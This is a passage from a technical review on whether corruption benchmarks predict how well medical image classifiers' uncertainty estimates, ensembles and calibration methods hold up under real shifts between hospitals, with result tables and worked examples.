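This pattern did not hold when Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on 10,015 skin photographs and applied 15 types of corruption, including black corners and printed characters. ECE rose together with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive training on similar images and not from the design of the networks. They did not test the skin classifiers at an outside hospital, so their study links corruptions to real shifts only for everyday photographs. It does show that a hospital should run any corruption test on its own retrained classifier,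 because the same design can give the opposite result on everyday photographs.

### A score built from corruptions

Some methods slightly corrupt each test image and assign higher confidence if the prediction stays the same. If synthetic changes were good substitutes for real ones, these confidence scores should have an advantage under real shift.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested perturbation consistency in 201 evaluations on photographs and medical images. They mildly altered each image in six ways: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their score combined the share of predictions that stayed the same with the average change in confidence. On unaltered test data, it detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen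 weights, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explain the result with a short proof. An alteration can change the predicted class only if it moves the network's raw outputs enough to close the gap between the top two classes. The ordinary output already contains that gap, so the alteration adds information only if it moves the outputs further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same gap. They found almost no such difference on unaltered data.

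Under noise corruptions of CIFAR-10, the consistency score helped, and it helped more where softmax was more overconfident. The gain did not transfer to families of shift absent from training. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions were also stable when the images were mildly altered. This was partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test sets, a form of population shift. Correcting for the difference removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. A developer who had judged the score by its results on noisy photographs would have overestimated how many of these errors it would catch.

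## Whether conclusions from corruptions hold in real clinical data

Many more studies test uncertainty methods on real shifts alone than on both corruptions and real shifts. Studies that use only real shifts can't show whether a corruption benchmark would have ranked the same methods correctly on the same task. They can still test the three general claims that readers took from corruption benchmarks: that deep ensembles give the best uncertainty under shift, that the calibration methods that do best on corrupted images are robust, and that a model's uncertainty rises as its accuracy falls.

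### Ensembles on tissue slides from new hospitals

An early test in pathology favoured ensembles. *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* (Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on slides from six sites to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It compared a single network, an ensemble of five, Monte Carlo dropout, and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The tests used new slides from two of the training hospitals, slides from an outside hospital, and slides of lymph nodes with cancer that had spread from the colon.

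| Method | ECE: training hospitals | ECE: new hospital | ECE: colon cancer | Error AUROC: training hospitals | Error AUROC: new hospital | Error AUROC: colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.9 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.1 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 78.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.6 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Mixup | 4.2 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 | 71.5 |

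The ensemble had the lowest ECE on all three tests and ranked errors best on both shifted ones. However, the new hospital was an easier test than the training hospitals. The single network classified 94.3% of patches correctly there, compared with 90.5% at the training hospitals, and every method was better calibrated there. On colon cancer, where accuracy fell below 80%, the ensemble's lead over the single network in ranking errors shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9. Thagaard and colleagues report one value per method without a spread, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

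In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller benefit on almost the same task. They trained on slides from two Dutch centres and tested on slides from a Swedish one. Accuracy was about the same on the Swedish slides (91.8%) as on Dutch test slides (91.4%). On the Swedish slides, the error AUROC was 0.779 for the softmax output of a single network and 0.791 for an ensemble of five, a gain of 0.012. The gain on the Dutch slides was slightly larger, at 0.020.

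Dropout did far worse than softmax in this study, with an error AUROC of 0.622 on the Swedish slides. But Thagaard and colleagues had found dropout slightly better than softmax on nearly the same task, using the same kind of dropout, with a single layer before the output and 50 runs per image.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also report that the entropy of the ensemble's prediction did worse than plain softmax on the Swedish slides, with an error AUROC of 0.766. This result is doubtful because, with two classes, entropy ranks cases in exactly the same order as the measure based on how far the average tumour probability is from 50%, which scored 0.791. The two measures gave identical results on the Dutch slides. The gap between them on the Swedish slides must come from the calculation, not from the change of hospital.

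*Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader comparison, using Camelyon17 slides from five Dutch clinics. It tests a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image, as well as an ensemble version of each. The new clinics used a scanner that also appeared in the training data in the weak shift, and other scanners in the strong shift.

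The table shows the results for the strong shift. The referral score is the accuracy on retained patches, with both classes weighted equally, averaged over all referral rates. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Referral score: training clinics | Referral score: new clinics | ECE: new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.0378 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.0385 |
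| Dropout | 0.886 | 0.961 | 0.0470 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.0447 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.0582 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.0570 |
| Variational inference | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.0493 |
| Variational ensemble | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.0608 |

In the new clinics, the variational ensemble had the best referral score despite having the worst calibration. The single network had the best calibration, so a developer who chose by expected calibration error (ECE), the measure that made ensembles popular on corrupted photographs, would have picked the method with the worst referral score.

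Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice. They tested four methods with and without ensembling under two shifts, which gives eight comparisons. In their published values for the new clinics, ensembling raised balanced accuracy in seven comparisons, lowered ECE in five and raised the referral score in only four. This fits what Bernhardt and colleagues found on ordinary medical test sets.

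These rankings are fragile because the dataset has only 50 annotated slides, and a few of them can change the order. Scores are higher at the new clinics than at the training clinics because some of the new clinics' slides contained unusually large tumours, which are easy to classify. When Mehrtens and colleagues held out each clinic in turn, no method was consistently the best.

### Why averaging helps some networks more than others

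Larger tests outside medicine give ensembles stronger support. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets with real shifts. Three involved classifying images: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, and microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches. On these three, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks by a wide margin.

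They also used a signed version of ECE to show the direction of the calibration error:

Signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc_b − conf_b)

Without the absolute value, the sum over bins reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Ensembles were almost always less confident than single networks, and they tended to be underconfident where the single networks were already fairly well calibrated.

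The confidence of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the individual networks, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the diagnosis. Suppose one network gives a patient a 99% probability of disease and another gives 40%. The first predicts disease with 99% confidence and the second predicts health with 60% confidence, so their average confidence is 79.5%. The averaged prediction is disease, with only 69.5% confidence. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence, which is common in older networks under corruption. Hekler and colleagues found that some newer designs are already underconfident on ordinary photographs, and for such networks averaging makes calibration worse unless a further correction follows.

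Averaging also helps little if the members are too similar. On two text classification tasks, Seligmann and colleagues found no benefit from ensembles of a pretrained language model. They suspect that the members ended up with nearly the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained weights. This could matter for medical imaging, where developers now often adapt one large pretrained model. However, ensembles of the image networks did help, even though those networks also started from shared weights and initially differed only in their last layers.

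Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. Four of the tasks are medical: breast density on mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, retinal photographs from other countries, and tissue slides with other staining. Under shift, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members, whether the models were trained from scratch or adapted from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad collections of images. Roschewitz and colleagues drew the members at random from a pool of different models, so the members probably disagreed more than copies of one model would. It remains unclear how much an ensemble of copies of a single medical foundation model would gain.

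Ensembling does not guarantee that calibration will carry over to another dataset. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that had a low calibration error on TN5000, the dataset used for training. Neither the ensemble's calibration nor the referral thresholds set on TN5000 transferred well to a second dataset, TN3K.

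Much of the evidence in pathology comes from Camelyon17. Seligmann and colleagues left this dataset out of their main comparison because they traced much of the loss of accuracy in new hospitals to batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using averages from the training images. Some failures on Camelyon17 may therefore come from a design choice that developers could change.

### Retinal photographs from another country

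The main evidence against ensembles comes from Band and colleagues, who trained models on 35,126 American retinal photographs and tested them on 2,929 from India. On the American test images, mean-field variational inference had an AUC of 83.3%, compared with 90.3% for a deep ensemble of three networks. The table shows the results on the Indian images as the referral rate rose. All values are percentages, averaged over six runs or six ensembles.

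| Method | AUC: no referral | AUC: 50% referred | AUC: 70% referred | Accuracy: no referral | Accuracy: 50% referred | Accuracy: 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Dropout ensemble | 94.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
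| Variational ensemble | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

The ensemble's uncertainty failed when judged by AUC, but not when judged by accuracy or calibration. When the ensemble referred 70% of the images, its AUC fell from 94.2% to 67.4%, while that of variational inference rose from 91.4% to 93.0%. Referral still raised the ensemble's accuracy from 87.5% to 90.1%. Averaged over all referral rates, the ensemble's accuracy was slightly higher than that of variational inference (91.0% against 90.5%), but its AUC was 8 points lower. The ensemble was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.13.

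AUC can fall after referral partly because the mix of remaining patients changes, but the accuracy figures also show a real problem. The ensemble's accuracy peaked at 92.4% with half of the images referred and then fell. Of its most confident 30% of predictions, 9.9% were wrong, compared with only about 4% of the next 20%. A clinic that referred 70% of these images to doctors would still leave about 87 wrong predictions unreviewed. The single network did worse, because its error rate on the retained images was higher after 70% referral than before any referral.

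Comparing an ensemble of three ordinary networks with a single variational network is also not quite fair. When Band and colleagues averaged three variational networks, the result beat the ordinary ensemble on every measure after referral, so averaging does not explain the ordinary ensemble's weaker results. Averaging helped both variational and ordinary networks, but did not help dropout networks after referral.

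The dropout ensemble shows how misleading the original test set can be. On American images, it was the best of all 12 methods at every referral rate in the published results, with an accuracy of 98.4% at a referral rate of 70%. On Indian images, referring 70% raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Choosing it for its American results would have meant an accuracy 6.3 points below that of the best method at that referral rate, compared with an average of 4.5 points below for a random choice.

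A developer who checked only AUC before referral would have missed all of this. Every method had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones, and nearly all met the British standard for automated retinopathy screening, which requires 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

Variational inference did poorly in Band and colleagues' other real shift, from at most moderate to severe retinopathy, so the results above do not make it a safe choice in general. With half of the severe cases referred, accuracy was 86.7% for variational inference, 89.8% for the deep ensemble and 99.5% for dropout. Dropout was the best method after referral in this shift, although it was among the weaker ones in the other.

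The advice to use ensembles by default mostly holds up in real clinical data. Ensembles usually improve accuracy under real shift and often improve calibration. They improve decisions about which patients to refer much less reliably, and in the retinal test they still made many confident errors.

### Calibration methods that won on corrupted photographs

The second claim faces a direct test in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. Energy-based calibration had achieved the best published results on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It builds on temperature scaling but divides the raw outputs by a different number for each image. To choose the number, it first computes a quantity called energy from the raw outputs z_c for the classes c:

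F(z) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The number then depends on whether the image's energy is more typical of correct predictions or of errors. The method learns this difference from the ordinary calibration images and a small set of images unrelated to the task (photographs of textures in this study).

This gives the method an advantage over other methods, which normally use only images from the task. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore also ran the energy-based method without the textures and added the textures to the calibration data of the other methods. Since a texture has no correct diagnosis, they labelled each one with equal probabilities for all classes. They recommend adding about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images.

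The texture images improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even though they look nothing like mammograms or tissue slides. When the rival methods also used them, there was no significant difference between the methods. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method and gave the most consistent results, so the advantage under real shift came from the extra images rather than the more complicated formula.

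Adding unrelated images to the calibration set can reduce calibration error at a new hospital but increase it at the original one. As a simplified example, suppose a two-class network gives every image the same confidence and is right on 95 of 100 calibration images. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 95%. Adding ten textures, each labelled as 50% one class and 50% the other, lowers the best single confidence for all 110 images to (95 + 5)/110, or about 91%. This reduces the calibration error from five percentage points to about one at a new hospital where the network is right 90% of the time, but raises it from zero to about four at the original hospital.

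Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. On several tasks, including the X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, the methods that were best calibrated under shift could be clearly worse on ordinary test images. A hospital that uses a classifier on its own patients and those of a newly acquired clinic can't assume one correction will suit both groups.

For ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse, both on ordinary images and under shift, probably because averaging had already lowered confidence and the textures lowered it too far. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave the best results under shift, although correcting the averaged prediction worked better on ordinary images.

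Density-aware calibration gave mixed results under real shift, although combining it with the energy-based method had given the best results on corrupted photographs. Density-aware calibration lowers the confidence for images whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. It clearly helped on mammograms from other scanners, made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some of the methods, and changed little on chest X-rays.

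Without any correction after training, networks trained with two penalties on overconfidence (label smoothing and entropy regularisation) had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. With correction, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

The energy-based method, which did best on corrupted photographs, was also among the best under real shift, so a developer who picked it for its corruption results would still have chosen well. The claim holds in that limited sense, but a simpler method did equally well. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration with ECE and the Brier score and did not test referral. For a single network in the two-class tasks, temperature scaling would not change which patients are referred at a fixed referral rate, with or without textures.

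### Whether uncertainty rises when accuracy falls

This claim can be about a whole dataset or about individual patients. For a dataset, it means average uncertainty rises when a classifier does worse. Band and colleagues came close to testing this by measuring how well uncertainty distinguished shifted images from ordinary ones. In that test, an AUROC below 50% means the model tended to be more certain about the shifted images.

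On the Indian photographs, the deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.5% and the AUROC was 41.7%, so the ensemble tended to be more certain where it was less accurate. The problem was more serious for the single network on severe retinopathy, where accuracy fell from 87.9% to 74.4% with an AUROC of 44.0%. Every image in that test was diseased, so the network missed about a quarter of the severe cases without becoming generally less certain. High confidence was still justified for many of these images, because severe disease is often easy to see.

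In other cases uncertainty rises, but too little. When Thagaard and colleagues moved from breast cancer at the new hospital to colon cancer, the single network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 79.0% and its ECE rose from 2.1% to 11.8%. They report that the networks became more overconfident. If the single network was overconfident at all levels of confidence, its average confidence on colon cancer was about 91%, so its average uncertainty was about 9%, while its error rate was 21%.

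For individual patients, the claim means that wrong predictions are more uncertain than correct ones, which referral depends on. The evidence for this is more encouraging. In the new clinics tested by Mehrtens and colleagues, accuracy generally rose as they removed the most uncertain patches, with most of the gain coming from removing the first 20%. The exception was test-time augmentation under the weak shift, where accuracy stopped improving after about half of the patches were removed. Referral also worked for whole slides, which are closer to a clinical decision than patches. When models predicted a genetic feature of colorectal cancer, removing uncertain slides from two held-out centres improved accuracy, and ensembles did better than single models.

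Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found that uncertainty was much less useful for lobular breast cancer than for the more common ductal type, which accounts for about 70% of cases. Both test sets came from the Swedish centre and contained the same 3,480 healthy patches. Each also had 3,480 tumour patches of one type, so any difference in the results is due to the tumours.

| Measure | Ductal | Lobular |
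|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 82.3% |
| Error AUROC: softmax | 0.829 | 0.663 |
| Error AUROC: deep ensemble | 0.842 | 0.678 |

The network missed about 800 more tumour patches of the lobular type, and its uncertainty was also much worse at identifying errors on that type. The ensemble beat softmax by about the same small margin on both types, so it did not make up for the loss. Lowering the threshold for calling a patch cancerous from 50% to 10% improved accuracy on lobular cancer to 85.4%, but reduced softmax's error AUROC to 0.574, not much better than chance. A hospital with more patients with this rare type would therefore see more errors, and uncertainty would detect them less reliably.

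### Detecting a shift and detecting errors

If uncertainty does not reliably rise with the error rate, a method that detects unfamiliar images may not be good at finding mistakes. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 classifiers of fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. The main task was to recognise whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The other three were to recognise the scanner model, the type of image and the mother's weight group. They trained five classifiers for each combination of task and uncertainty method. The eight methods included dropout, temperature scaling and a low-compute form of ensemble.

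The shifted images came from another site with similar scanners and from African clinics with less advanced ones. The anatomy classifiers were less accurate at the other site and even less accurate on the African images. For nearly every uncertainty method, networks trained to recognise scanners were the best at detecting images from a new source. But when Wong and colleagues used uncertainty to decide which anatomy predictions to withhold, the scanner networks' uncertainty generally worked less well than the anatomy networks' own.

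A network that has learned to tell scanners apart assigns high uncertainty to a fetal brain image from an unfamiliar old scanner, even if the anatomy is obvious. Referring that image uses a doctor's time without preventing an error, while an unclear image from a familiar scanner is not referred.

Thagaard and colleagues found a similar reversal. They tested whether uncertainty could distinguish squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer type absent from training, from the new hospital's lymph node slides of breast cancer patients. Mixup did this best, with an AUROC of 86.3%, compared with 73.2% for the ensemble and 59.8% for dropout. But it was the worst of the four methods at detecting errors on colon cancer. All of the methods still classified the unfamiliar cancer with accuracies between 87.5% and 89.7%, so flagging every such image would mostly have flagged correct predictions.

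Results from Band and colleagues show that the relationship between shift detection and accuracy after referral can change direction between two real shifts. Their tables give 12 methods' AUROC for detecting shifted images and their accuracy after 70% of cases are referred. The rank correlation calculated from these values is 0.87 on the Indian photographs and −0.88 on severe retinopathy. On the Indian photographs, the methods that were least overconfident about the new images also made fewer confident errors. On severe retinopathy, the best shift detector was an ensemble of a variant of variational inference, with an AUROC of 79.7%. It was uncertain about severe cases because it often failed to recognise them. Its accuracy was 54.4% before referral and 60.6% after 70% of cases were referred. Dropout was the worst at detecting the shift, with an AUROC of 34.9%, but it made no errors on the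 cases it retained.

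## Why the two kinds of test can disagree

A developer who picks an uncertainty method by its results on corrupted images relies on four premises:

1. Software corruptions resemble real changes in how images are made.
2. Confidence scores respond in the same way to both.
3. Changes in patients and labels matter little.
4. The order of the methods survives averaging over corruption types.

Whether corruption results predict uncertainty quality under real clinical shift depends on the dataset and the new hospital. This could explain why they ranked methods well for X-rays from a new site but almost in reverse order for new subtypes of skin lesion.

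### Do corruptions resemble real changes in acquisition?

CT software reconstructs each slice from X-rays measured at many angles, and the reconstruction method affects whether the noise appears as fine grain or coarse blotches. Gaussian noise in a corruption benchmark is always fine grain, which largely averages out over an area. With a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, the average over a 100-pixel lesion fluctuates by only 0.008. If the noise instead forms 25-pixel blotches, within which all the pixels brighten or darken together, the lesion contains only four independent values, and its average fluctuates by 0.08/√4, or 0.04. The same noise level per pixel can therefore hide a faint lesion in one scan and leave it visible in another.

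Reconstruction settings also change several properties at once. A sharp setting makes edges crisper and noise stronger, while adding synthetic noise leaves edges unchanged. Software blur is a closer match for a smooth setting, which softens edges and reduces noise.

Stain changes also differ from software brightness changes because they darken some parts of an image more than others. Pathology laboratories colour tissue with dyes, and the share of light that passes through the slide falls exponentially with the amount of dye. If a laboratory doubles the dye, a pale area that let through 90% of the light now lets through 81%, while a dark cell nucleus goes from 50% to 25%. Subtracting a fixed amount of brightness in software would darken both equally. Pathologists look at nuclei to identify cancer, so the real change is largest in features that matter for the diagnosis.

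Visual resemblance is a poor guide to whether a synthetic corruption predicts performance under the real condition. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how well networks segment road scenes under synthetic corruptions and in real snow, in fog and at night. Across networks, the correlation between performance in synthetic and real snow was 0.87, although the two look different to people. The correlation was 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between a synthetic brightness change and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

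In medical images, synthetic corruptions sometimes do resemble real shifts. Bungert and colleagues inspected an X-ray collection they had held out as a new site and found that its images were blurrier than the training images. Their benchmark included motion blur, which may be one reason it ranked confidence scores so well for X-rays.

A realistic type of corruption must also be applied at a realistic strength. Agnihotri and colleagues used severity level 3 because earlier researchers had judged level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and Shet and colleagues chose the strength by eye. Neither group based its choice on measurements of how much images vary between hospitals.

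The labels can therefore be misleading. Maganti's "mild" setting for retinal photographs combined slight blur with noise of standard deviation 0.02, a quarter of the lowest ImageNet-C setting for large images. This combination lowered the Dice score by 0.247, while the strongest bias field in Shet and colleagues' brain scans lowered it by only 0.018. The tasks differ, but the labels alone would lead a reader to expect the opposite.

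### Training that resembles the test

A network can also do well on a corruption benchmark because its training resembled the test. Developers often augment their training data with randomly altered copies of images, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant way to improve robustness to corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that a test can be unfair even when its corruptions are left out of training. They tested networks on motion blur after training them without it. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while colour changes gave no benefit. The geometric training overlaid shifted copies of an image, which can look much like blur.

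To measure such overlap, they described each alteration by the average change f it causes in a network's internal features. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d = min_a ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

Here a runs over 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme, and E[f(c)] is the average for the corruption. Because the formula takes the minimum, a scheme counts as close if even a few of its alterations resemble the corruption. Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 augmentation schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, so networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations.

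They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would make about the same number of errors on both. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
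| AugMix (several alterations overlaid) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points on the first benchmark to 1.1 on the second, where it also fell behind AutoAugment. Robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not show this pattern, so a harder second benchmark would not by itself explain the drop.

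Mintun and colleagues measured errors but did not measure confidence. Their result is directly relevant to AURC, which includes the classifier's error rate, but it does not show how augmentation affects the ranking of errors by confidence. A developer can reduce the problem by training all methods with the same augmentation and testing them on some corruptions unlike any in that augmentation.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

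Heavy blur or noise removes evidence from an image. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This happened on eight datasets, with both synthetic and natural shifts. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the frequency of each class in the training data. They traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar images produced weaker signals, so the terms that do not depend on the input dominated the output.

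This drift helps referral only if the training classes are reasonably balanced. If half of the training images show disease, the predicted probability of disease for a badly blurred image drifts towards 50%, and the image is referred to a doctor. But screening data often have few diseased patients. If only 5% of the training images show disease, the prediction drifts towards 5%, so the model predicts "healthy" with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their finding.

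The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues added impulse noise (scattered very bright or dark pixels) to photographs of faces, an age-estimation network's predictions moved away from the constant, toward higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In Shet and colleagues' study of brain scans, a strong bias field hardly changed a single network's confidence, so corruptions do not always flatten probabilities.

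An image from a new hospital can instead be clear but have features that suggest the wrong diagnosis. Bungert and colleagues found such cases among skin lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering, where some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The classifier's internal representations of these lesions fell among those of benign lesions, and it confidently classified them as benign. The photographs had no loss of detail that would have lowered its confidence.

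Bungert and colleagues inspected these examples but did not count how many silent failures had this cause. Corruptions can also produce misleading evidence, not just remove evidence. In the same study, brightening a photograph made a malignant lesion look benign and caused a silent failure. The drift that Kang and colleagues measured also occurred on natural shifts, including skin images from another country. The two kinds of test therefore overlap, and it is still unknown how often new hospitals produce misleading rather than missing evidence.

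Changes inside a network are not enough to tell whether its predictions have become less reliable. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* examined maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. In one network, the influential regions were less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital for five of six findings. In another, those regions became more concentrated on the chest for some findings and less for others.

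### Networks that look equal until the data shift

Two copies of the same network can also respond differently to the same shift. Many different networks fit the training data equally well and score about the same on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on strongly pixelated ones. Copies that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another.

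They found the same problem with a real change of equipment. Ten retinal classifiers differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their disease AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) does not easily explain all of the extra variation. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

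The best method on a new camera may therefore rank first because of its random seed. A corruption test of the same network might not reveal this, because copies trained with different seeds can do best under different corruptions.

### When ensemble members share an error

Deep ensembles use this variation, since disagreement between the members lowers the confidence of the average. This helps only if the members disagree when they are wrong. An ensemble makes a very confident error only when all its members make the same error. For example, if three networks give a wrong class an average probability of 97%, each of them must give it at least 91%.

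Figures from D'Amour and colleagues show that shared errors can be common. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of their ResNet-50 copies agreed on 49.1% of images, but each copy was right on 25.9%. Even if both copies were right on exactly the same images, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of the images, or 31% of each copy's errors. For larger networks that started from the same pretrained weights, the same calculation gives at least 47% of errors.

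Shared pretraining may make an ensemble less useful, and Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) offer a possible reason in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. Training can lead networks to different regions of low error, and networks from the same region gave the same wrong answer more often than networks from different regions. They cite earlier work in which networks trained further from shared pretrained weights ended up in the same region. Their own experiments used handwritten digits, small photographs and satellite images.

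The medical evidence comes from segmentation. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) added small output layers to 11 fixed pretrained networks and compared Dice scores case by case on five tasks. Average correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96 for pairs of models built on the same or closely related pretrained networks, and between 0.23 and 0.68 for other pairs.

Choi and colleagues convert the correlation between failures, ρ, into an effective number of independent models:

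M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Four models with a failure correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 4/2.5, or 1.6 models. Pools of four different pretrained networks had average effective sizes between 1.6 and 2.9, counting a Dice score in roughly the lowest third as a failure. Models that share a fixed pretrained part are more alike than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble, so their correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 would overstate how strongly failures correlate in an ordinary ensemble. The lowest correlations between different networks came from retinal photographs whose test images were from a different source than the training images, so a new source does not necessarily make models fail together.

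In *CANDOR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, averaging the models' predictions did not help on the hard cases. On 263 diseased images that were difficult for most of the 11 models, the averaged prediction missed 49%, while the individual models missed 43% on average. Over all diseased images, both missed about 22%. Averaging also produced fewer false alarms, so part of the difference on the hard cases may come from the position of the decision threshold.

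A misleading feature can make an ensemble's members disagree about an unfamiliar input, which reveals their uncertainty, or agree, which hides it. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) coloured handwritten digits by class, so that a network could learn the colour instead of the shape. They then tested ensembles of three networks on an unfamiliar digit. When the colour covered the whole image and matched the class in nearly every training image, the members mostly made confident predictions that contradicted one another. With a single coloured pixel that always matched the class, the members disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training.

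Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members is a separate warning of shift. They split the ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. Variance was higher on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared photographs with the same average uncertainty. Shet and colleagues found that disagreement rose faster than single-network uncertainty on corrupted brain scans, but they did not match cases by average uncertainty.

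There is also evidence that agreement between models can be trusted in some clinical data. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) applied a group of models to Covid-19 exam data from two Brazilian hospitals, where conditions differed between training and later use. Accuracy rose with the share of models that agreed and was close to chance when they split evenly.

Studies have measured the errors that ensemble members share on everyday photographs and in medical segmentation. Members may share more errors on images from a new hospital than on equally difficult corrupted images, but this is still a conjecture. A test would compare the members' errors on both kinds of image at the same error rate, which none of these studies did.

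### What changes in patients and labels do to confidence

Confidence can become wrong even if the image and the network stay exactly the same. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease after seeing an image:

p / (1 − p) = LR × π / (1 − π)

π is the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. LR is the likelihood ratio, how many times more often such an image occurs among diseased patients than among healthy ones.

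Suppose an image has a likelihood ratio of 36 for a disease. At a hospital with 20% prevalence, the odds of disease before seeing the image are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The image raises them to 9, a probability of 0.90. At a clinic with 5% prevalence, the odds start at about 0.053 and rise to 1.89, a probability of 0.65. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated at the hospital will still give 0.90 at the clinic. Of 100 clinic patients with such images, 35 will be healthy, compared with 10 at the hospital. If the classifier refers only cases with confidence below 0.80, it will refer none of these patients.

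The change also affects which patients should be referred first. The table adds a second image, B, which the classifier calls healthy.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 36 | 0.44 |
| Probability of disease at 20% prevalence | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of disease at 5% prevalence | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Correct confidence at 5% prevalence | 0.65 | 0.98 |

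At the hospital, the two predictions are equally likely to be correct. At the clinic, A should go to a doctor well before B, but the classifier still ranks them equally. Temperature scaling cannot separate them, so the developer would have to adjust the odds for the new prevalence.

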